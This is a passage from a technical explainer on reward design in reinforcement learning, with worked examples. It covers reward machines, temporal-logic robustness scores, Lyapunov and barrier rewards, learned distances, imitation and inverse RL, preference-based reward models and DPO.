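*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that the reward is Markov once the agent's state includes the reward machine's state. Q-learning with a table of values then converges to the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The designer needs a labelling function, a piece of code that detects A, B and C. The machine's memory is finite, so it can't express a goal that requires counting without limit.

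Because the designer wrote the machine, the algorithm can also work out how the machine would have responded in other states. If the robot reaches B before A, it gets no reward, but it would have received a reward of 1 if the machine had been in the state where B comes next. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, CRM, updates the value estimates for every machine state after each step, so the robot learns the way to B even while it is looking for A. CRM also converges to the best policy when the values are stored in a table.

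With CRM, a simulated running robot that earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points completed about nine laps per run by the end of training. The same learning algorithm without CRM was no better than random after 30 million steps. Another method, which learned a separate policy for each stage, completed only about six laps because it ran at full speed to each point and overshot before turning round.

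The machine can also supply a potential for shaping. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat it as a small MDP in which the agent may choose any event, and compute the value v of each machine state. At γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 while waiting for A and 1 while waiting for B. They use Φ = −v, and point out that this rewards the agent for failing. They attribute the problem to the rule that all terminal states must have the same potential, but the minus sign is also a cause. With Φ = v, in line with Ng and colleagues' suggestion, shaping subtracts 0.9 or 1 when the agent enters C. Either sign leaves the best policy unchanged.

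In the experiments, shaping helped Q-learning in grid worlds but did not help in tasks with continuous states. The potential changes only when the machine changes state, so it does not guide the robot on the way to A or from A to B. This lack of guidance probably matters more in a large continuous space.

### Where learning from logic is intractable

A designer might prefer to maximise the probability of satisfying the LTL formula itself, with no discounting. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that for most formulas, no algorithm can do this reliably. A reliable algorithm must output a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a finite number of steps, which may depend on the size of the environment. This is possible if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies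 the formula. "A now and at the next step" meets this condition, but "eventually A" and "never C" do not.

Their counterexample uses two environments in which the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability p, the other leads to a bad state with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The environments differ only in which action can lead to the good state. An agent that always takes the right action is certain to reach the good state eventually, and one that always takes the wrong action never will. But until it first leaves the starting state, the agent can only guess which action is right. If p is one in a million, 1,000 tries have about a 0.1% chance of revealing anything, and for any number of tries, p can be small enough that the agent will probably learn nothing.

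The result applies to algorithms that know nothing about p. If the designer knows that p is at least 1%, 459 tries have a 99% chance of revealing which action is which. A deadline also restores the guarantee, because a fixed number of steps then determine whether the formula is satisfied.

Discounting is another solution, and reward machines usually rely on it. With a reward of 1 for the good state and γ = 0.99, choosing the wrong action when p is one in a million loses only about 0.0001. But discounting changes the goal. Suppose one route to B always succeeds and takes 100 steps, while another takes 10 steps but leads into C half the time. The safe route is worth 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37 and the risky one 0.5 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.46, so the agent takes the risky one, even though the safe route is better under the logical formula.

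### Scoring how well a run satisfies a formula

The basic reward machine gives no credit for nearly reaching A. Signal temporal logic (STL) can, because it describes measured quantities, such as position or speed, with conditions of the form h(x) ≥ 0 and explicit time limits. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses the standard robustness score, which measures how strongly a run satisfies or violates a formula:

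- The condition h(x) ≥ 0 has the score h(x).
- "Not" reverses the sign of a score.
- "And" takes the minimum of the scores it joins, and "or" takes the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over the time window, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

A positive score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it doesn't. This property is called soundness.

Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give the example of a robot that must "eventually be between 5 and 10" and visits positions 11, 6 and 7. The score at each position s is min(10 − s, s − 5), which gives −1, 1 and 2. The run satisfies the formula with a margin equal to the maximum score, 2.

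Only one instant determines this score. Moving the last position from 7 to 7.1 raises the score to 2.1, but moving the second from 6 to 6.5 changes nothing. Adding the condition "always stay below 11.5", which has scores of 0.5, 5.5 and 4.5 and therefore a minimum of 0.5, makes the combined score min(2, 0.5) = 0.5. Only the first position matters now, and getting closer to the middle of the target region does not raise the score. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem.

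Concentrating on the worst condition can help. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) reports that a real robot trained on a robustness score succeeded in every trial of a task that involved reaching a slot, avoiding obstacles and timing its gripper. With the comparison reward, it never learned the timing. The paper also warns that the score is sensitive to units, so if one condition uses centimetres and another metres, the agent may work only on the wrong one.

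The score also applies to a whole run, so the agent may not receive it until the end. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines STL with reward machines and tracks an interval that must contain the final score. For example, after positions 11 and 6, the final score for "eventually between 5 and 10" must be between 1 and 2.5, where 2.5 is the margin at the centre of the region.

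### Smoothing the score

To make more instants count, a designer can replace each minimum with a smooth approximation called log-sum-exp:

smooth min = −(1/β)·ln(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₘ)).

The smooth maximum is (1/β)·ln(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₘ)). In the example, the scores −1, 1 and 2 have a smooth maximum of 2.35 at β = 1. Raising the second score slightly now raises the smooth maximum by 0.26 times as much, and raising the third slightly raises it by 0.71 times as much. At β = 10, the smooth maximum is almost exactly 2, and the second score again has practically no effect.

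*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) bounds the error of the smooth minimum and maximum. The smooth minimum is never above the true minimum, the smooth maximum is never below the true maximum, and both are within ln(m)/β of the true value, where m is the number of values compared. For 100 time points and β = 10, the error is at most 0.46.

This smooth maximum makes the score unsound because it can exceed the true maximum. If a robot misses a target by 0.1 at each of 100 instants, the true score for "eventually reach the target" is −0.1, but the smoothed score is −0.1 + 0.46 = 0.36, which wrongly indicates success. Errors in the minimum are safer because they only make a successful run look like a failure. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) therefore uses a different smooth maximum that never exceeds the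 true one, so a positive score still proves success.

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no way of scoring "and" can have three desirable properties at once: soundness, smoothness everywhere and idempotence, which means that equal scores combine to that same score. Suppose two conditions have scores x and y. When x is 0 and y is positive, a sound and continuous combined score must be 0, because it changes sign when x does. The same holds with x and y swapped. The combined score is therefore flat in each direction separately at the point where both are 0, and a smooth function must then also be flat when x and y rise together. But idempotence requires the combined score to rise as fast as they do.

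One proposed compromise is a score that is sound and gives some credit for improving conditions other than the lowest-scoring one, but has kinks where conditions tie for the minimum. In a test, a simulated robot had to keep visiting two nearby regions, with at most four seconds between visits to each. Runs using this score succeeded 20–25% faster than runs using the exact score. But when the robot had no controller to guide its exploration, only 60% of 25 runs found a workable solution, compared with 84% for the exact score, which was less likely to lead to a plan the robot couldn't carry out. With even weak guidance, all runs succeeded with either score.

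Li, Ma and Belta compared a method using the smoothed log-sum-exp score with an established method that received the exact score at the end of each run. The two did about equally well when a simulated car had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. When the car had to visit three goals in order, the smoothed method learned faster and ended with a better policy. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so smoothing may not explain the whole gain. Within the smoothed method, less smoothing gave better results up to a point.

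In *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, Singh and Saha (2022) argue that a training reward doesn't have to be sound. Their score is smooth and avoids shadowing but isn't sound, and they report that it consistently beat four other scores in continuous control tasks. They still measured the trained controllers' safety with the exact score. Using separate scores seems sensible, since training needs a useful slope but doesn't need the guarantee required for the final check.

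### Lyapunov functions and short horizons

Engineers often want a system to settle at a target, such as an upright posture or a steady gait. A Lyapunov function W works like a measure of leftover energy: it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, define a control Lyapunov function as one that some available action can lower from every other state:

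min over actions of W(s′) − W(s) < 0.

Any policy that lowers W at every step brings the system to the target, so one can verify that a policy will eventually reach the target by checking that each step lowers W.

If the unstable machine from earlier, s′ = 1.2s + a, has a cost of s² + a² per step, an agent with γ = 0 considers only the current step's cost. It can't change the present s, so it minimises the cost by choosing a = 0, and s grows by 20% per step. Westenbroek and colleagues add W(s′) − W(s) to the cost. With W = 2s², the agent minimises a² + 2(1.2s + a)² and chooses a = −0.8s. The next state is 0.4s, so s shrinks toward zero even though the agent looks only one step ahead.

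This term resembles potential-based shaping with Φ = −W, but it deliberately leaves out γ, because at γ = 0 ordinary shaping would add only −Φ(s), which is the same for every action and gives no guidance. Without γ in the term, the new cost has the same optimal policies as the old one only at γ = 1.

However, the best policy for that problem is guaranteed to stabilise the system at every discount factor if some action always lowers W by at least the cost of the step. W = 2s² meets this condition. For an ordinary cost, the corresponding guarantee requires γ > 1 − 1/C, where the best long-run cost is at most C times the current state's cost. If C is 100, γ must be above 0.99. With the Lyapunov term, a policy can also be further from optimal and still stabilise the system.

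The savings in data were large. In simulation, a four-legged robot needed about 2,000 steps to reach a level of speed tracking that took about 24,000 steps with a standard cost, even with the best discount factor for each. A two-legged robot with links twice as heavy as those in its controller's model greatly reduced its error after 40,000 steps, while the standard cost had not done so after 1.2 million. On a real four-legged robot, five minutes of data at γ = 0 clearly improved tracking.

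All of this depends on a reasonable W. Designers usually derive it from an approximate model of the robot, and a crude model was enough for the four-legged robot. When a pole on a cart was too difficult to analyse by hand, Westenbroek and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and used its value function as W. A wrong model can produce a W that no action can lower. For example, if the unstable machine's motor can't push harder than 0.1, s grows from 1 to at least 1.1 whatever the agent does. A larger γ can partly compensate, because it lets the agent accept a temporary rise in W.

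Recent work with humanoid robots uses W in a bounded reward. *Terrain Consistent Reference-Guided RL for Humanoid Navigation Autonomy* (2026) pays, for each movement the robot should track,

w₁·exp(−W/σ₁²) + w₂·exp(−[Ẇ + αW]₊/σ₂²).

Here Ẇ is the rate at which W changes, and [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is a kernel, so it is almost flat far from the target. But the second term reaches its full value, w₂, whenever W is shrinking at a rate of at least αW, at any distance from the target. It also equals w₂ when the robot stays exactly on target, so the robot gains nothing by drifting away and returning.

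*CLF-RL* (2025) tested Lyapunov-based rewards on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, in simulation and on hardware. These rewards improved tracking at high speeds compared with standard rewards, and performance varied less when the researchers altered the robot's simulated properties. In this form, the Lyapunov function W makes the reward dense, but its proof of stability doesn't carry over, because the robot can let W rise if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

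### Barrier functions and safety

A control barrier function h describes where the system is safe instead of where it should end up. It is positive inside the safe region and negative outside. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) gives the condition

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a function that is zero at zero and rises with h. A system that starts in the safe region and always obeys this condition never leaves it.

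Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and α(h) = 0.5h. The robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.1 from 20 centimetres away. A designer can turn this into a penalty of

−w·max(0, −(ḣ + α(h))).

A robot 20 centimetres from the wall and approaching it at 0.5 metres per second receives a penalty of 0.4w. This penalty applies before any collision and grows with the size of the violation, whereas a plain penalty for hitting the wall would be zero until the collision.

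A penalty doesn't enforce the condition, though. If a shortcut past the wall earns an extra 5 and the penalties along it total 3, the agent will take it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that violations can still occur, especially early in training, and that the results depend heavily on the penalty's weight. A weight that is too low doesn't prevent accidents, and one that is too high makes the agent overcautious. To guarantee the condition, the designer has to filter each action before the robot carries it out, or build the condition into the training problem as a constraint. The designer also needs a valid h, which is often hard to find.

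Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, used barrier values as a reward for connected vehicles at a simulated four-way intersection. This reward gave better task performance than two hand-made rewards and worked well across the range of settings they tried. This is some evidence that a barrier-based reward can be easier to tune than hand-made ones, even if its weight still matters.

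### Distances that respect walls

Many hand-written rewards use the straight-line distance to a goal. The maze below shows how this can mislead. Each number is the path distance, the fewest moves from that cell to the goal.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Centre | 5 | wall | 1 |
| Bottom | 6 (start) | wall | 0 (goal) |

The next table follows the only route from start to goal.

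| Moves made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 2 | 2.24 | 2.83 | 2.24 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Path distance | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Laplacian distance | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.41 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0 |

Straight-line distance makes the first two correct moves look like mistakes, and after four moves the agent seems no closer to the goal than when it started. The path distance falls by one with every move.

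The path distance between two states can depend on the direction. For example, jumping off a ledge might take one move and climbing back ten. A quasimetric is a distance that allows d(s₁, s₂) to differ from d(s₂, s₁). It is still zero from a state to itself and obeys the triangle inequality, d(s₁, s₃) ≤ d(s₁, s₂) + d(s₂, s₃).

If each move earns a reward of −1, nothing is random and γ = 1, then the path distance d to the goal is exactly −V\*, as *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) explains. Shaping with Φ = −d therefore uses V\* as the potential. Each optimal move then earns 0 and any other move earns less, which makes the reward as dense as it can be. For an agent that can move at unit speed in any direction, the distance also has a slope of exactly 1, so it has no flat stretches, although it can still jump from one side of a wall to the other.

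The path distances have to be learned, because anyone who knows them all has already solved the task. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) shows that quasimetrics are equivalent to optimal values for reaching goals, so a neural network restricted to quasimetrics can still represent the optimal values. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) describes the training method, which sets the distance across every recorded move to 1 and pushes all other pairs of states as far apart as possible. In the maze, six recorded moves connect the start to the goal, so the triangle inequality keeps the distance between them from exceeding 6.

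The designer doesn't need a map, but the recordings have to cover the maze. If nobody recorded a move across the top, nothing limits the distance between the two sides. The learned distances also depend on the learning method. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise states from the same run, recovers distances for the policy that made the recordings. Nearby places will therefore seem far apart if that policy wandered.

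### Distances from the graph Laplacian

Another approach treats the states as a graph, with an edge between any two states that are one move apart. The graph Laplacian is the matrix

L = D − A,

where A records which states share an edge, and D records how many edges each state has. If x assigns a number to each state, then xᵀLx adds up the squared differences across all the edges. *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this as a measure of smoothness, with smaller sums meaning that x changes more gradually from state to state.

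The eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues are the smoothest non-constant assignments. They serve as coordinates for the states, and the Laplacian distance is the ordinary distance between them. The last row of the table above uses only the first eigenvector. The distance falls with every correct move, but it changes less near the two ends of the corridor, so the agent gets a weaker signal close to the goal.

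In *The Laplacian in RL* (2018), shaping with this distance outperformed both a sparse reward and one based on straight-line distance. *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021) found that the smoothest coordinates were the most useful for shaping. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adjusted the coordinates so that distances better reflect how hard it is to reach one state from another. Its agents reached the same performance in fewer than half the steps.

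A reward made from only a few of these coordinates is necessarily smooth over the graph. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) explains that this filters out sharp variations. That is a drawback if the true objective contains any. For example, the reward could not clearly separate a single dangerous cell in a large room from the safe cells next to it.

Computing the coordinates exactly requires the full graph, and *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) notes that the computation grows with the cube of the number of states. Newer methods estimate the coordinates from recorded moves instead. The graph then reflects the policy that made those moves, so a corridor that the policy rarely used may look longer than it is. The standard Laplacian also treats edges as the same in both directions, so unlike a quasimetric, it can't represent the ledge.

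### Matching an expert's run

The Wasserstein distance, which comes from the theory of optimal transport, can also compare two runs. A designer who has a recording of an expert can score an agent's run by the least total work needed to move its observations onto the expert's. *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (2023) gives the usual formula. If both runs have T observations, the reward for the agent's observation i is

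rᵢ = −Σⱼ c(oᵢ, oⱼᵉ)·μ(i, j).

Here c is the cost of moving observation oᵢ to the expert's observation oⱼᵉ. Each observation in either run has a weight of 1/T. The plan μ sets how much weight moves from each oᵢ to each oⱼᵉ so that the total cost is as low as possible.

Suppose the expert visits positions 0, 1 and 2, the agent visits 0, 1 and 1.5, and the cost is distance. The lowest-cost plan matches the positions in order, so the rewards are 0, 0 and −0.5/3 ≈ −0.17. The agent gets feedback about each observation without any hand-written measure of progress.

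This reward still guides the agent when the two runs have nothing in common, because moving towards the expert lowers the transport cost. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (2023) contrasts this with measures such as the KL divergence, which ignore how far apart the points are. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) derives the reward from an equivalent form of the transport problem, in which the reward is the function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 that best separates the expert's behaviour from the agent's. This constraint makes the reward smooth in the sense that it can't jump between points that are close under the chosen distance.

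The designer must supply that distance as well as the recording. With straight-line distance in the maze, an agent at the start would appear close to the expert's final position. The rewards also depend on the agent's whole run, so they change as its policy changes. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (2023) points out that rewards stored from earlier runs no longer add up to the current distance, which complicates algorithms that learn from old experience.

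The formula also ignores order. An agent that visits 2, 1 and 0 matches the expert's positions perfectly and gets the highest possible reward for doing the task backwards. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) identifies this as a failure of transport rewards when an agent must reach subgoals in sequence and the recording runs at a different pace. A reward machine would enforce the order, but the designer would have to name the subgoals and write code to detect them.

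## How are rewards derived from demonstrations and human judgments?

People can often demonstrate a task, or recognise a good attempt at it, even when they can't write a formula for it. Researchers therefore fit reward functions to data, usually recordings of an expert or people's judgments about which of two attempts is better. They hope the fitted reward will also score behaviour outside the data.

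### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning derives a reward function from an expert's behaviour. In the simplest version, the behaviour must be optimal under that reward function.

A demonstration can be optimal under many different rewards, including useless ones. Suppose someone records a robot moving along a line straight from 0 to 10. That path is optimal under a reward of 10 at the goal, but also under a reward of 1 at the goal or −1 per step. It is even optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then has the same return, but an agent trained on that reward would have no reason to move.

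The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early remedy, which is to choose the reward under which the expert beats every other policy by the largest margin. This rules out the zero reward but still assumes that the expert is optimal, which people rarely are.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for mistakes. It assumes that the probability of a run τ grows exponentially with its return:

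P(τ) = e^(R(τ))/Z,

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the run and Z is the sum of e^(R(τ)) over all possible runs. The algorithm then looks for the reward that makes the recorded runs most probable.

Suppose a commuter has three routes to work and takes them 7, 2 and 1 times in ten days. The best fit gives the routes returns of ln 7 ≈ 1.95, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and 0. If all three returns were zero, the routes would be equally likely, and the recorded choices would be about 19 times less probable than under the best fit. Adding 5 to all three returns doesn't change the probabilities, because the factor e⁵ cancels against Z. If the commuter had taken the first route every day, the best fit would make its return infinitely higher than the others, so in practice the designer has to limit the size of the rewards.

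Most tasks have too many possible runs to list. The algorithm instead adjusts the reward's parameters θ in the direction

(average of ∇_θ R(τ) over the expert's runs) − (average of ∇_θ R(τ) over the runs that the current reward predicts).

This raises the reward for whatever the expert does more often than predicted and lowers it for whatever they do less often. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a route's length and its number of hills, the adjustment stops when the predicted averages of those features match the expert's. Many distributions over runs have the same averages, and the exponential formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages.

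Predicting the runs takes the most computation. Yu and colleagues note that dynamic programming can compute Z in small, discrete tasks, while continuous tasks need estimates from samples. If the environment is random, the formula would also treat a lucky outcome as the expert's choice. A later version, maximum causal entropy, applies the exponential rule to the value of each action instead.

Adversarial methods avoid computing Z by training a second network, the discriminator, alongside the policy. Its output D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. In the best-known method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the agent's reward is −ln(1 − D), as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, so the reward increases with this probability. Another method, adversarial inverse reinforcement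 learning (AIRL), is usually associated with the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), known as the logit. With a perfectly trained discriminator, the logit is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the agent's for a given state and action. Yu and colleagues explain that a discriminator of a particular form recovers the maximum-entropy reward. GAIL's reward, by contrast, is useful only during training, because once the agent matches the expert, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and the reward is constant.

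The sign of the reward matters here too. GAIL's reward is always positive, so it favours long runs whether or not they resemble the expert's. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared several reward formulas in simulated robot tasks. GAIL's formula did much better than the others in tasks where a fall or a dropped object ends the run, but its advantage disappeared when the discriminator could also score what happens after a run ends. Much of its apparent success at imitation therefore seems to have come from rewarding longer runs.

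### Learning from comparisons

Judging is often easier than demonstrating. Someone who can't do a backflip can still say which of two robots did it better. The usual model of such judgments is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A))/(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the gap between their scores. If A scores 1 higher than B, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

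To build a reward model for a language model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. Yu and colleagues note that AI models now supply some of these judgments. The developers then train a network to give each answer a score, minimising

−ln P(the preferred answer wins)

averaged over the pairs. If the network scores the preferred answer 1 higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores it 1 lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is about 2.7 times as strong.

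The formula puts everyone's preferences on a single scale. If half of the judges strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the fitted gap between their scores is 0, the same as if every judge were indifferent. The formula also can't represent a cycle. If 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A, each gap would have to be 1, but the three gaps must add up to 0. The best fit gives all three the same score.

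The developers next train the language model to score highly. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared, so they penalise the model for moving away from its original policy, π_ref. For a prompt x and answers y, the objective is the average over the model's answers of

r(x, y) − β·ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

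### Direct preference optimisation

This objective has an exact solution. Define a new policy

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·e^(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

β·ln Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π\*).

Only the second term depends on the policy π, and it is largest when π = π\*. The best penalised policy therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). If β = 1 and all answers were equally likely at the start, this is the maximum-entropy formula again.

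Suppose the original model gives answer A, which has reward 1, with probability 0.2, and answer B, which has reward 0, with probability 0.8. With β = 0.5, A's weight is 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and B's is 0.8, so A's probability rises to about 0.65. With β = 5, it rises only to 0.23.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β·ln(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β·ln Z(x).

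In the example, the first term is 0.59 for A and −0.41 for B, and the second is 0.41 for both, so the terms add up to the original rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B.

The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to avoid needing a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β·ln(π/π_ref) and adjusts the policy to predict people's choices. This is ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs, so the model doesn't have to write new answers during training.

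The equivalence is exact only if the policy can represent π\* and training finds it. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so halving both leaves the loss unchanged, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. If people always prefer A to B, the loss keeps falling as B's probability shrinks towards zero, for any β, so the penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves.

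### What the data leave undetermined

Even unlimited data may not single out one reward, a problem known as partial identifiability. The earlier catalogue of harmless reward changes comes from Skalse and colleagues' analysis of this problem, which worked out which changes cannot be detected from each kind of data. The table assumes unlimited data from one fixed environment, and noise that follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a known scale.

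| Data | What stays undetermined | Enough to find the best policy there? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an optimal expert | Everything except which actions are best in the states the expert visits | Yes |
| Runs by an expert who makes exponentially distributed mistakes | Potential-based shaping, the split of reward between an action's outcomes, and rewards the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Exact returns of complete runs | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards the agent can never reach | Yes |
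| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at every start, and rewards the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments everything but the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always |

Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones, because how often people choose A over B indicates the size of the gap in reward. If they choose A 73% of the time, the gap is 1, and at 95% it is about 3, but perfect judges would choose A every time in both cases. Suppose an agent can take a certain 4 or an even chance of 10 or nothing. Perfect judges would reveal only that 10 is better than 4 and 4 is better than 0, and a reward that replaced the 10 with 6 would fit their answers equally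 well. The gamble would then average 3 instead of 5, and the agent would wrongly take the 4. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends on people making mistakes exactly as the formula assumes.

Ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. The data used to train a language model's reward model don't determine any term that depends only on the prompt. This doesn't affect the language model's training, because the model doesn't choose its prompts. But a developer who uses the scores to compare answers to different prompts may be comparing arbitrary numbers.

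An optimal expert's runs leave the ranking of other policies almost entirely open, which is a drawback when training doesn't find the best one.

The more serious problem arises when the environment changes. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability and the true reward is 5 for each, the expert's behaviour also fits rewards of 1,000 for A and −990 for B, because the average is the same. In a new environment where the action always leads to B, a learner that inferred those rewards would assign the action −990 instead of 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities differ, a reward learned from such data can give an action any average value. This applies to robots that learn a reward in simulation and use it in the real world, but only if the reward can depend on the next state.

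Data from several environments can help determine the rewards. For example, suppose the designer knew an action's average reward both when outcomes A and B are equally likely and when one is nine times as likely as the other. Those two averages would determine the rewards for A and B. Combining different kinds of data from one environment is less promising, because most kinds leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined.

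### Why a discriminator can become a step function

A learned reward also has to be one that an agent can learn from, and a discriminator that does its job too well is not. Suppose an expert robot walks at 1.0 to 1.1 metres per second, while the untrained agent manages 0 to 0.3. Let the discriminator see only the speed v and have the form

D(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(v − 0.65))).

Any positive k separates the two groups perfectly, but the training loss keeps falling as k grows, so training steepens the curve toward a step at 0.65. The table shows how much GAIL reward the agent gains by speeding up from 0.2 to 0.3.

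| Steepness, k | Reward at 0.2 | Reward at 0.3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.153 | 0.220 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At k = 100 the logit would still rise, from −45 to −35, but large negative rewards encourage an agent to end its runs early. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a method for training legged robots, therefore replaces any logit below −2 with −2, which makes this stretch flat as well.

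In practice, discriminators receive many measurements at once, which makes it easier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* using AMP (adversarial motion priors), an adversarial method that teaches simulated characters to move like recorded people. They paused a walking policy at several points in its training, the last after five million samples, and retrained the discriminator against it. Within 75 updates, the discriminator was right every time, and both its slope and its scores for the agent's motions had fallen towards zero.

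A discriminator can distinguish an agent's motion from the demonstrations by differences unrelated to how well the agent moves. Zhang and colleagues point out that fitting recordings of human motion to a robot's body can leave the feet sliding or sinking into the ground. A robot obeying physics can't reproduce these errors, so the discriminator can use them to identify the recordings.

### What smoothing achieves

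The usual remedy is a gradient penalty, which adds to the discriminator's loss

λ·E[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − c)²],

where c is a target slope, often 1, and λ is the penalty's weight. Training typically applies it at points between the expert's data and the agent's. It encourages the discriminator to be Lipschitz continuous there, although it doesn't guarantee this. In the walking example, a maximum slope of 1 limits k to 4, the first row of the table. The discriminator is then less certain who is who, but the agent gains from every increase in speed. Spectral normalisation is an alternative that rescales each layer of the network so that it can't stretch differences between inputs.

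In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) tested a gradient penalty on the discriminator, using six simulated robots. Their agents were off-policy, meaning they also learned from stored experience. Without the penalty, the agents learned almost nothing. Spectral normalisation and less clear-cut training labels helped, but still left them far short of the expert. With the penalty, they came close to the expert's performance. Penalising only slopes above the target worked equally well, so keeping the discriminator from getting too steep seems to be enough.

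Blondé and colleagues suggest that narrow peaks in the reward create peaks in the critic, which mislead a policy that follows the critic's slope. This fits their finding that agents that trained only on fresh experience and relied more on complete returns reached top performance without the penalty. Two of these robots learned faster without it, but the penalty helped with the humanoid, which was the hardest to control.

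Orsini and colleagues dispute that the penalty is necessary. They trained more than 500,000 agents while varying dozens of settings. On the four easiest tasks, they got excellent results without explicit smoothing when the other settings were right. An unsmoothed discriminator worked best with a learning rate more than 100 times lower than the agent's. Smoothing mattered more on harder tasks and with human demonstrations. Spectral normalisation did best overall, and gradient penalties did about as well as dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to prevent overfitting.

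In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also limit a network's Lipschitz constant, though less directly. A discriminator that learns slowly probably stays smooth too, because it has less time to become steep. The two studies are therefore compatible if the discriminator needs some restraint but not a particular kind. The evidence that it specifically needs a gradient penalty comes from one set-up with a fixed training time.

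Smoothing a learned reward, like smoothing a hand-written one, doesn't guarantee a smooth value function. The proof in *On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness* (2021) also requires a limit on how strongly the current state can affect later rewards.

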